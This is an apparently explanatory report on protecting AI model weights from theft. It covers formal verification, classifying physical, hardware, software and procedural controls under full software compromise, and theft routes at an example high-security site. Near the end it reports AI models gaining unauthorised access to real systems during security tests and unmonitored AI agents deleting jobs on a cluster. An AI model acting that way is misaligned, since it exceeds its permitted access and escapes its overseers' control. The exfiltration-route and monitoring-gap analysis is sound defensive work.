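The seL4 project says nobody has found a functional defect in the 10,000 verified lines since the developers completed the main proof in 2009. Small defects have turned up in every kind of unverified code in the kernel. The clean record is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a program in which people found one defect every five years on average would still have a 5% chance of going 15 years without one. The record is consistent with the proof, which is much stronger evidence.

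The guarantee depends on assumptions, which seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists. The table gives the ones that matter most for weights.

| What the proof assumes | How the assumption could fail |
|---|---|
| About 340 lines of assembly code (on Arm) are correct | A mistake in the code that enters and leaves the kernel |
| About 1,200 lines of boot code are correct | The kernel starts in a state that the proof doesn't cover |
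| The hardware works as the model predicts | A supplier or intruder has altered the chip |
| No device with direct access to memory misbehaves | A network card overwrites the kernel |
| The model includes every channel that can carry information | A program signals to another through timing, which the proof leaves out |

The system also has to be configured correctly. If an administrator gives two programs write access to each other's memory, even a correct kernel will let each alter the other.

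Two of these limits make seL4 a poor fit for a server full of accelerators. Accelerators and fast network cards read and write memory directly, so their drivers would need proofs as well. Servers also have many processor cores, and the multicore version of seL4 is among the unverified configurations in which developers have found defects. A verified kernel is much better suited to a small, single-core device that does one job at the edge of a Weight Enclave.

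### The case for an exemption

A proof removes much of the uncertainty about undiscovered flaws. That uncertainty makes it sensible to assume that software can be fully compromised. seL4's proof, for example, rules out buffer overflows, which attackers have relied on for decades. In a buffer overflow, a program writes past the end of the memory set aside for it.

Some independent evidence suggests that proofs work. The seL4 project cites a study in which researchers spent about six years of processor time trying to make CompCert, a verified compiler, produce wrong code. As of early 2011, CompCert was the only compiler they had tested in which their tool could not find such an error.

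Cost used to be the main objection to formal verification, but that objection is much weaker now. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how its AI model Claude, in a collaboration with the verification company Theorem, proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. According to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026), the proofs run to 180 million lines. That is about 1.5 million per library, far more than anyone could read.

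Nobody needs to read proofs written by AI, because the proof checker rejects wrong ones. *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero, 2026) makes this point about its own work on cryptographic code, where AI systems write the proofs and the core of the proof language Lean checks each one. The British funding agency ARIA likewise says that "speed from AI does not require trust in AI" (quoted in *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back*, 2026).

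Other results from autumn 2026 cover software closer to what a Weight Enclave would use. *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026) reports over three million lines of Lean proof for the core cryptographic protections of the messaging app Signal, down to machine instructions. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a proof about a complete program running as a Linux process on the type of processor most servers use. Because the method works on machine code, it doesn't depend on a particular compiler or programming language.

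It also seems unfair to trust an unproved circuit over a proved program, since engineers design chips in code too, and that code can contain mistakes. The checks on AI chips have many gaps. *AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification* (2026), a survey, lists reliable reference answers and suitable models of accelerators among the unsolved problems. Its case study examines a single module of an open-source accelerator, the one that receives configuration requests.

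This argument is partly right, but it better supports raising the standard for hardware than lowering it for software. An engineer can check every case for a small filter, but an accelerator's memory isolation is far too complicated for that, so it needs its own list of assumptions.

Proofs may eventually cover both software and the hardware it runs on. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) describes how one specialist spent five weeks using consumer AI subscriptions to verify every layer from an application down to a chip design ready for manufacture. The strength of the proof varies by layer, and the author doesn't claim that other researchers could do the same.

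### The case against

A proof applies only to a particular piece of code, so seL4's proof becomes irrelevant if an attacker replaces seL4 with a malicious kernel. The proof protects against an attacker who exploits flaws, but stopping one who installs new code requires another control, such as a storage chip that nobody can write to. Verified software that depends on such a chip is partly a hardware control.

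The software and hardware outside the verified component are a bigger problem. A verified kernel can keep an application and a logging program apart, but the application still has to read the weights. An attacker who takes over the application can send the weights out through any connection the kernel allows it to use, even if the kernel enforces its rules perfectly. A management controller or network card with direct access to memory could bypass the kernel.

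Proofs for the software closest to the weights are at an early stage. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* describes the Keystone project, which has only recently begun building verified software to serve AI models. The project aims to prevent failures such as one customer's queries leaking to another on the same GPU. Fonseca notes in *Full-stack verification is the new trend* that a start-up is writing a formal description of PTX, a low-level language for NVIDIA's GPUs, so that it can prove GPU programs correct.

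Even established software can be hard to verify. Galois' *High Voltage* describes an attempt, funded by RAND, to verify about 1,200 lines of Linux code that set up encrypted connections. The whole Linux kernel has tens of millions of lines. Galois hopes to do in days what used to take years, but says a detailed account of what went wrong would be an equally acceptable outcome.

A wrong specification is harder to notice than a missing proof. Suppose a developer proves that a limiter never lets more than 2,000 bytes of packet contents leave per second. The proof can be correct even though the specification leaves out the packets' address fields, where a thief can put the weights. The proof checker would not report a problem, because the program meets the specification.

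Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that specifications have become the bottleneck now that AI does much of the proving. They work for a verification company, so they have an interest in saying experts are still necessary, but the argument is sound, because an AI that writes both the program and its specification can make the same mistake in each. Microsoft reduces this risk for its cryptographic library SymCrypt by deriving specifications from published standards (Microsoft, *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code*). No published standard defines what a particular developer's Weight Enclave should let out, so that part of its specification can't be derived the same way.

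The label "verified" can also mislead. The makers of libcrux, a cryptographic library, advertised it as high-assurance software. Symbolic Software (2026), a critic of the library, reports that in November 2025 an engineer found that the same starting value produced different keys and signatures on two kinds of computer. An assessor who sees such a label should ask which lines of code the proof covers, on which processor, and what it establishes about them.

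### Whether finding bugs could be enough

Ordinary software may not need proofs to be reliable. If AI can find flaws quickly and cheaply, developers could fix them before attackers exploit them, and assuming full software compromise would then be too pessimistic.

AI is good at finding bugs. Tolmach and Klaus report that Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, had a model write a formal description of some of the company's software, and a couple of short prompts led to 16 sets of fixes. Anthropic also found bugs in the 123 libraries that had gone undetected for years, even though the libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that constantly tests open-source code with automatically generated inputs.

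These results also show how much earlier searches had missed. The Linux project patched about a thousand kernel vulnerabilities in one month, which could likewise mean that vulnerabilities are running out or that a very large number remain. Better evidence that they are running out would be a steady fall in serious new discoveries in heavily examined code while the search tools kept improving.

An attacker needs only one flaw, so the defender has to find nearly all of them. Suppose a system has 1,000 flaws, any one of which would let an attacker in, and the attacker has a 10% chance of finding each flaw the defender misses.

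| Share of flaws the defender fixes | Flaws left | Chance that the attacker finds at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100 | 99.997% |
| 99% | 10 | 65% |
| 99.9% | 1 | 10% |

The 10% figure is a guess. It would be too high if both sides used the same AI models, because the remaining flaws would be the ones those models can't find. It could be too low for an SL5 attacker. The attacker also benefits from any delay in installing fixes, since a published fix shows where the flaw was.

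AI is also improving at attack, as AISI's simulated network showed. Anthropic says that AI can now easily find and exploit bugs and that the standard defences are no longer sufficient. The verification firm Galois takes a similar view in *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This*. Both companies promote verification, but bug-finding falls short here even if their claims don't hold for every program. A search that finds no bugs doesn't show that the software has none, so bug-finding alone shouldn't change a verdict under full software compromise. It is still well worth doing, because most attackers are not at the SL5 level and every fixed flaw makes their work harder.

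### A data centre built around partitions and proofs

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes a purpose-built SL5 facility for running finished models. Its security relies partly on formal proofs. The design divides the system into strict partitions, called realms, and uses data diodes to keep some traffic one-way. Formally verified protocols govern what passes between realms. The developers would include only the features the facility needs and apply formal methods to its most critical parts, from the original concept down to the circuits.

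These parts belong in different classes. A diode with no return transmitter needs no proof about software. A partition depends on physical separation if each realm has its own machines and no cable bypasses the approved links, but it depends on software if a hypervisor divides one machine between realms. The classification should list the assumptions behind the verified protocols, because a correct protocol can still run on a compromised computer.

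The design's stated limits are restricted connectivity, restricted physical access and fixed software. Fixed software helps the assessor, because a proof applies only to the version that was proved, but it is a drawback for operators and would be a serious obstacle for a laboratory that changes its models and tools every day. RAND therefore recommends the design for national security, emergency response and pilot projects rather than for general use.

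RAND also says that developers could build such a centre now with proven technologies, and it recommends starting on detailed design and prototypes. This claim is only about feasibility, so an assessor would still have to examine whatever gets built. Gekker and colleagues rank formal verification ninth in importance on their agenda, one place below the secure weight module. They argue that proving even the properties that people can define precisely would leave an AI agent far fewer ways to attack its surroundings.

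### The conditional entry

The assessor should record verified software as a fourth kind of enforcement, alongside physics, hardware logic and human procedure, and mark it "conditional". Exempting all verified software, or none of it, would give a developer too little information. To qualify, a program needs a machine-checked proof that the machine code it actually runs rules out the forbidden act. Something other than software must keep that code in place, and unverified software must not be able to bypass the code. A program that misses any of these requirements counts as ordinary software.

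Suppose the only line out of a Weight Enclave runs through a limiter on a small single-core computer. The limiter is a program running on seL4, and the developer has also verified the limiter itself and the network driver. The entry could look like this:

| Item | What the assessor records |
|---|---|
| Property proved | At most 16 kilobits per second leave, counting every part of each packet, at fixed intervals |
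| Code covered | The exact machine code of the kernel, driver and limiter |
| What keeps it in place | A storage chip with its write line physically disconnected |
| Assumptions | The boot code and assembly are correct, the hardware is genuine, and no other device can reach the memory |
| What cancels the entry | A new software version, a different processor or an extra cable |
| Verdict if the assumptions hold | Holds up to the limit: 2 terabytes take two years to leave after 16-fold compression |
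| Verdict if they don't | Fails: at the port's full 100 megabits per second, the same theft takes 2.8 hours |

Each assumption also needs the name of someone who has checked it and the date of the check. The entry applies only to the weights, not to keys.

The assessor should then calculate the site's result twice, once with every conditional entry counted and once with all of them treated as ordinary software. They should be treated this way together because several controls may run on the same verified kernel, and a mistake in its boot code could defeat them all. Averaging the two results would require a probability that the assumptions are true, and nobody has the data to estimate one.

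In this example, the report would read "two years if the listed assumptions hold, 2.8 hours if they don't". The developer can then decide whether to accept depending on those assumptions or remove the dependence by adding a link after the limiter that physically can't carry more than 16 kilobits per second.

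## Classifying the controls of a whole site

A real site has many controls, and a thief looks for the gaps between them. Suppose a developer has built a site to the SL5 draft, with one Weight Enclave that holds 2 terabytes of weights. The servers stand in racks that weaken radio signals by 100 decibels, inside a Red Zone whose walls weaken them by another 60. Answers leave the enclave on a single line, which a filter physically limits to 3 kilobits per second. Anything too large for that line leaves on encrypted drives. Everything entering the enclave, including new code, comes through a data diode.

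The assessor first writes down the assumptions. The attacker controls all the software on the site, including firmware and the management and monitoring systems. The leak limit is 25 gigabytes over two years, which is a fifth of the model's size after 16-fold compression. A limit this low would suit a laboratory that produces nearly 19,000 tokens per second, if nine-tenths of the output stays in the enclave and the rest compresses to a tenth of its size.

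### Fifteen controls and their verdicts

The table covers the main controls that Thiergart and colleagues call for. Each verdict applies to the weights unless the last column lists something else.

| Control | What stops the act | Group | Software still involved | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air gap | No cable to any outside network | Physics | None, but links to other sites need their own entry | Holds |
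| Outbound cap | A filter on the only outgoing line | Physics | None | Holds up to 24 gigabytes in two years |
| Shielding | Metal racks and walls, filters on the power supply | Physics | None | Holds up to about 1 megabyte in two years |
| Protected cabling | A hardened pipe and the person who inspects it | Physics and human procedure | The alarm | Detects only |
| Accelerator isolation | Circuits that firmware directs | Hardware logic under software control | Firmware and signed programs | Fails |
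| Key store | A circuit with no command for releasing a key | Hardware logic | Programs that ask it to decrypt | Holds for the key, fails for the weights |
| Signed firmware | A signature check in the accelerator | Software | The check, and the manufacturer's build and signing systems | Fails |
| Two link encryptors | Programs in two boxes | Software | The firmware and settings of both | Fails |
| Approved-software list | A program that compares code with the list | Software | All of it | Fails |
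| Dual authorization | A server that counts two approvals | Software | The server and both screens | Fails |
| Two-person presence | The second person | Human procedure | The roster, if a program draws it up | Holds for what the person can see |
| Entry vestibule | Bolts that a controller releases | Software | The controller, sensors and badge list | Fails |
| Vetting | Nothing directly | Human procedure | Personnel records | Fails on its own |
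| Content screening | A detection program, and reviewers who see what it flags | Software | The detection program and the queue for reviewers | Fails |
| Traffic monitoring | A program that raises an alarm | Software | All of it | Fails |

The figure for shielding counts only the racks and assumes a leak as strong as the background noise across a full gigahertz.

Nine of the fifteen controls fail, and the share would probably be higher in a full inventory. Version 0.1 of the draft focuses on measures that take years to arrange, such as buildings and chips. It leaves most other controls to existing government baselines, and many of those controls run on software.

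### Entries that look wrong at first

The entry vestibule fails despite its steel doors, because software releases the bolts. Cameras don't help, since a guard at a monitor sees only what the video system sends, which could be an old recording. The draft also bans cameras inside the Red Zone, so the second person may be the only witness there. A guard at the inner door who knows every custodian by sight would change the verdict to "holds" for strangers, at the cost of a salary for each shift.

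Signed firmware is only as safe as the process that signs it. At the manufacturer, engineers write the code, a build server compiles it, and a signing device adds the signature. If an attacker controls the build server, the signing device will sign malicious firmware with the genuine key, and every accelerator will accept it, even though nobody has stolen the key and the accelerator's check has worked correctly. Thiergart and colleagues want outside developers' staff to have sensitivity levels like those of the laboratory's own staff. That may help against a bribed engineer, but it doesn't protect against a compromised build server.

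The classification of the two link encryptors as dependent on software is perhaps the hardest to accept. The draft follows the US National Security Agency (NSA) "Rule of Two" and requires at least two encryptors in series, from different manufacturers, on every connection between sites. As with two firewalls from different makers, this protects against a flaw in one of them, but the control still depends on software. The two encryptors may also share dependencies, such as a cryptographic library or the laptop that an administrator uses to configure them.

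The two encryptors may even share the underlying mathematics, and a break in an algorithm that both use would defeat them on the same day. In December 2026 the NSA said that undisclosed discoveries by leading AI companies pose a "significant threat" to encryption, according to *China-tied hackers use AI tool in CIA, FBI breaches*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. US officials added that the risk was not immediate and widespread. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether any number of encryptors can secure a long-distance link against a state.

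For accelerator isolation, the draft requires the developer to test a sample of accelerators before accepting a delivery, to confirm that they keep the host out and reject unsigned code. This can catch a bad design, but it is much weaker against a few altered chips, so a passing result may give the developer false confidence. If someone has tampered with 1% of a large delivery, a random sample of 50 has only about a 40% chance of including an altered chip, and that chip may still pass.

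Content screening is meant to stop poisoned training data and malicious prompts from entering the site. Thiergart and colleagues concede that the best available detectors are not good enough against sophisticated adversaries. Human reviewers examine what the detector quarantines, so an attacker who controls the detector can prevent anything from reaching them. The data diode behind the screening area matters far more than screening for protecting the weights. If a two-way cable replaced it, the weights could leave through the area that receives files from outside, bypassing the cap.

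Vetting makes the second person in the room more likely to be honest, but it does not stop any particular act. The assessor should therefore record it as support for two-person presence and not count it as a separate layer.

### Five ways out

A control that holds when software fails blocks a theft route only if it covers the whole route. The assessor therefore has to follow the weights from the accelerator to the thief and identify what would still stop the theft at each step.

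| Route | What still holds | Remaining gap | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | Outbound cap, data diode | None, if no other cable leaves the enclave | Holds up to 24 gigabytes in two years |
| Carried drive | Two-person presence, for objects that people can see | Hidden memory cards, and the contents of approved drives | Fails |
| Emanation | Shielding | A transmitter that someone smuggles into the room | Holds up to about 1 megabyte in two years, if nobody brings in a transmitter |
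| Stolen key plus encrypted copy | Key store, for keys that never leave it | The attacker can make a drive use a different key | Fails |
| Insider with signing rights | Outbound cap, data diode, shielding | The same gaps as for drives | Fails |

On the network route, the cap, rather than the air gap, limits how much of the weights an attacker can steal. The wider SL5 network has encrypted links to other sites, and an attacker who controls the encryptors can make them send readable data to someone listening on the long-distance cable. Because the weights must pass through the cap before they reach this network, the listener gets at most 24 gigabytes of them in two years. No such cap limits the theft of research results on the wider network by the same route.

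No control covers the carried-drive route from end to end. Two people may not notice a hidden memory card. The approval page, badge records and vestibule could each catch the card's owner, but all three depend on software.

For emanations, the racks reduce the equipment's own signals to almost nothing, but they can't weaken the signal from a transmitter that an accomplice hides elsewhere in the room and connects to a cable. Only the walls would weaken that signal, and with 60 decibels of shielding, the strong transmitter in the earlier example could still send out the compressed weights in 14 hours. Protection against this route therefore also depends on the people who search visitors, even though the main control is a metal box.

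In the stolen-key route, a thief copies an encrypted drive in transit. The key store protects the drive's proper key, which is small enough to get through the cap, but a compromised server can encrypt the drive with a key the attacker chose in advance. To close this route, the developer has to stop the thief from getting hold of the drive.

An insider with signing rights can approve a malicious program for the accelerators, which then treat it as legitimate, so the approved-software list and the isolation both help the insider. This gives the insider nothing beyond what full software compromise already grants, and the program still has to get the weights past the cap or the shielding, or someone has to carry them out. The insider is a bigger problem for an assessor who decided to trust signed code, because the insider can break that assumption without finding a flaw.

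A second signature helps less than it might because the two people who approve a program usually see only its name and a long string of characters on a screen. It would be better to have two teams compile the same source code on separate machines and compare the 64-character fingerprints of the results on paper before anyone signs. That would reveal code added by one of the build servers, but it would miss malicious code in the source.

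### Closing the drive route

The drive route is a good one to repair because the thief has to complete four physical steps in order. Completely blocking any one step would stop the theft, but people make mistakes, so the developer changes all four.

| What the thief has to do | Before the repair | After the repair |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the weights to something portable | Any server with a free port will do | Technicians have removed the ports, and one machine writes drives, with two mechanical key switches in its power supply |
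| Take it out of the rack | Electronic rack locks | Mechanical rack locks, and failed drives go into a shredder in the same room |
| Leave the Red Zone | Approval on a screen, and the vestibule | Two custodians check the serial number against a bound book, and guards search everyone who leaves |
| Get it to an outsider | One courier | Two couriers and a numbered seal |

The assessor then traces the route again. The attacker still controls what the drive-writing machine writes, and may well put readable weights on an approved drive. But that drive can go only to the other enclave, and two people accompany it the whole way. The memory card is now much less useful because no server has a slot for it. The verdict changes from "fails" to "holds", and the group is now human procedure, partly supported by physics.

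The new verdict still depends on at least one person in each pair being honest. With 2 recruits among 50 custodians, as in the earlier example, and one drive a week, the chance that drawing lots will assign both recruits to the same transfer within two years is about 8%. They have a better chance on ordinary shifts, when they could open a server and attach their own drive. If opening a rack takes three people, two recruits would have to deceive an honest colleague to do it.

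The repair also mostly closes the stolen-key route, because a thief who can't reach a drive has no encrypted copy to unlock, whatever key the attacker chose. Drives that left before the repair keep their old classification, since somebody may have copied one and be waiting for the key.

All this slows transfers and may tempt managers to ask for exceptions. A single server that keeps its port "for emergencies" reopens the route. The assessor should count the ports in person and record the date.

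### What Anthropic publishes

Existing laboratories don't claim to work like this. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists weight security among its "blocking interventions". The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) names ten controls from the report's appendix on weight security. The classification below is based on the post's short descriptions, so inspecting the equipment could change it.

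| Published control | Group | Verdict under full software compromise |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on outbound bandwidth | Software, unless the final limit is physical | Fails if a firewall or switch sets the limit |
| Two-party approval for access to weights | Software, with people reading screens | Fails |
| List of permitted programs | Software | Fails |
| Hardware security keys for logging in | Hardware logic in the key, software in the server that checks it | Holds for the login secret, fails for the weights |
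| Device authorization | Software | Fails |
| Restrictions on cloud storage locations | Software | Fails |
| Hourly re-authentication for privileged cloud accounts | Software | Fails |
| Network segmentation | Software, unless the segments have separate equipment and cables | Fails if switch settings divide the network |
| Central monitoring that looks for anomalies | Software | Fails |
| Rejection of privileged operations from unapproved network locations | Software | Fails |

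At most two of the ten controls, the bandwidth limits and the segmentation, could protect the weights after a full software compromise, and only if they were physically enforced. Outsiders can't determine how many would, because Anthropic redacted caveats on six of the ten controls without identifying those six in the public version.

The list makes more sense given the attackers it targets, which according to Anthropic's post are criminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies. Sophisticated insiders are out of scope, and so are states that combine several undiscovered flaws. Anthropic says that no frontier developer, itself included, currently meets the standard needed to stop them. A classification under full software compromise is therefore consistent with Anthropic's claims, and it shows how much of the present protection would have to change to meet that standard.

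These controls can support each other well against the weaker attackers. Suppose a thief hijacks a privileged session and loses it at the next hourly login. On an unrestricted line at 10 gigabits per second, the thief can copy 4.5 terabytes in an hour, more than two complete models of 2 terabytes each. If a working bandwidth limit holds the line to 1 megabit per second, the thief can copy only 450 megabytes in that time.

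Anthropic expects its position to get harder to defend because it is adding computing capacity at providers whose security varies, and because its models' hacking skills are improving faster than defences are maturing. It also says that each measure that stops people from misusing a model or copying it through its answers makes stealing the weights more attractive by comparison.

Some of the industry's security staff are thinking beyond their current controls. Thiergart and colleagues thank OpenAI's chief information security officer and Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer for contributing to the SL5 draft, though they note that this doesn't imply endorsement. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) describes another response, which reportedly includes OpenAI hiring from the CIA. This hiring belongs with human procedures. Like vetting,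 it doesn't stop any particular act, but people who have run or hunted spies should be good at finding attack routes that others have overlooked.

### The levels reported in December 2026

On 4 December 2026 the *Financial Times*, citing two people familiar with the matter, reported that OpenAI and Anthropic are at or just below Level 3 on RAND's five-level scale. Reuters said in a story carried by *The Jerusalem Post* that it could not verify the report and that neither company immediately answered its request for comment.

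*OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic disputed how the *Financial Times* characterised the assessments and said that RAND had carried them out without access to its internal systems. This is a fair objection to any precise score, since nobody can trace a control to its enforcement point without that access, but it is weaker against the general conclusion, because Anthropic itself puts state attackers out of scope.

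A level and a verdict also measure different things. A company could plausibly reach Level 3 largely with well-run software, so the rating doesn't show which controls would still work if that software were compromised. Two companies with the same rating could have very different protection left, for example if only one had a physical cap.

The same Reuters account describes a *New York Times* report that hackers suspected of links to China used an AI tool called Artex to breach several US agencies, including sensitive networks used by the CIA and the FBI. Reuters could not verify this either. If the report is true, intruders have breached sensitive networks used by organisations with far more experience of foreign spies than any AI laboratory has, which is a good reason to keep the wide scope as the default.

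### Errors that a reviewer can spot

The most common error is probably classifying a control by its label. RAND's list of controls for model weights includes "implement hardware-based encryption to secure model weights at rest". That could mean a drive that encrypts itself, a separate chip that holds the key, or ordinary encryption software that uses a fast processor instruction. A sign of this error is an enforcement point identified only by an adjective or a brand name. A reviewer can ask the assessor to show them the physical component that stops the theft.

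Assessors also leave out management networks. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) calls the management systems a "blast radius multiplier", because a compromise there can spread across a whole cluster. Guo and Tomlinson put identity management, auditing and monitoring in the same zone of a data centre as the tools that configure its servers, storage and networks. An intruder in that zone may be able to switch off a control and then delete the record of it. At the example site, one forgotten management cable bypassing the cap at 1 gigabit per second would let the uncompressed weights out in 4.4 hours. A reviewer can find this error by counting the cables at the back of a rack and comparing the number with the diagram.

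A related mistake is to accept a setting as an air gap. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. The models reached the internet because someone had misconfigured a test environment run by another company. No weights were stolen in these incidents, but isolation that depends on configuration can fail in the same way at a laboratory. A screenshot or policy document offered as evidence of isolation is a warning sign. The reviewer should ask whether a person would have to carry anything into the room to restore the connection, because there is no air gap if they wouldn't.

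Some inventories mistakenly have a single entry for "the model" and don't list the places where copies of it are stored. During a long training run, developers regularly save checkpoints so that they can resume after a fault. The Foundation for American Innovation points out that a checkpoint is also a portable copy of the model, and that existing standards don't adequately cover the systems that store checkpoints.

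Monitoring often gets credit without a figure for how much it covers. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the company's automated monitors read only 0.2% of one category of internal AI traffic. A random sample of that size has an 86% chance of including at least one of a thousand suspicious exchanges, but only a 0.2% chance of including a single decisive one. In a separate incident, unmonitored AI agents deleted a large number of jobs on a sensitive cluster, and staff found out because the jobs were gone. An entry that reads "monitored", with no percentage or response time, doesn't show how much activity the monitors cover or how quickly staff would respond.

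The hardest error to see is judging each control separately, because every line of the table can be right while the total is wrong. The sign of this error is a set of separate limits that nobody has added up. Suppose the developer of the example site had saved money by leaving out the shielded racks. With only the walls, a gigahertz-wide leak could carry 1,440 bits per second, or 11 gigabytes in two years. That amount and the 24 gigabytes that can pass through the cap are each within the 25-gigabyte limit, but together they come to 35 gigabytes, so the site fails even though both controls "hold up to the limit".

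Controls can also fail together because they depend on the same setting. From May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on Anthropic's traffic from outside contractors who give feedback on its models. The setting that disabled the classifiers also disabled the logging of their warnings, so the record that should have revealed the gap didn't exist. An inventory could easily have listed the blocking and the logging as two controls. A reviewer can catch this by sorting the table by the answer to "who or what can change its settings?" and looking for any server, account or setting that appears on more than one line.
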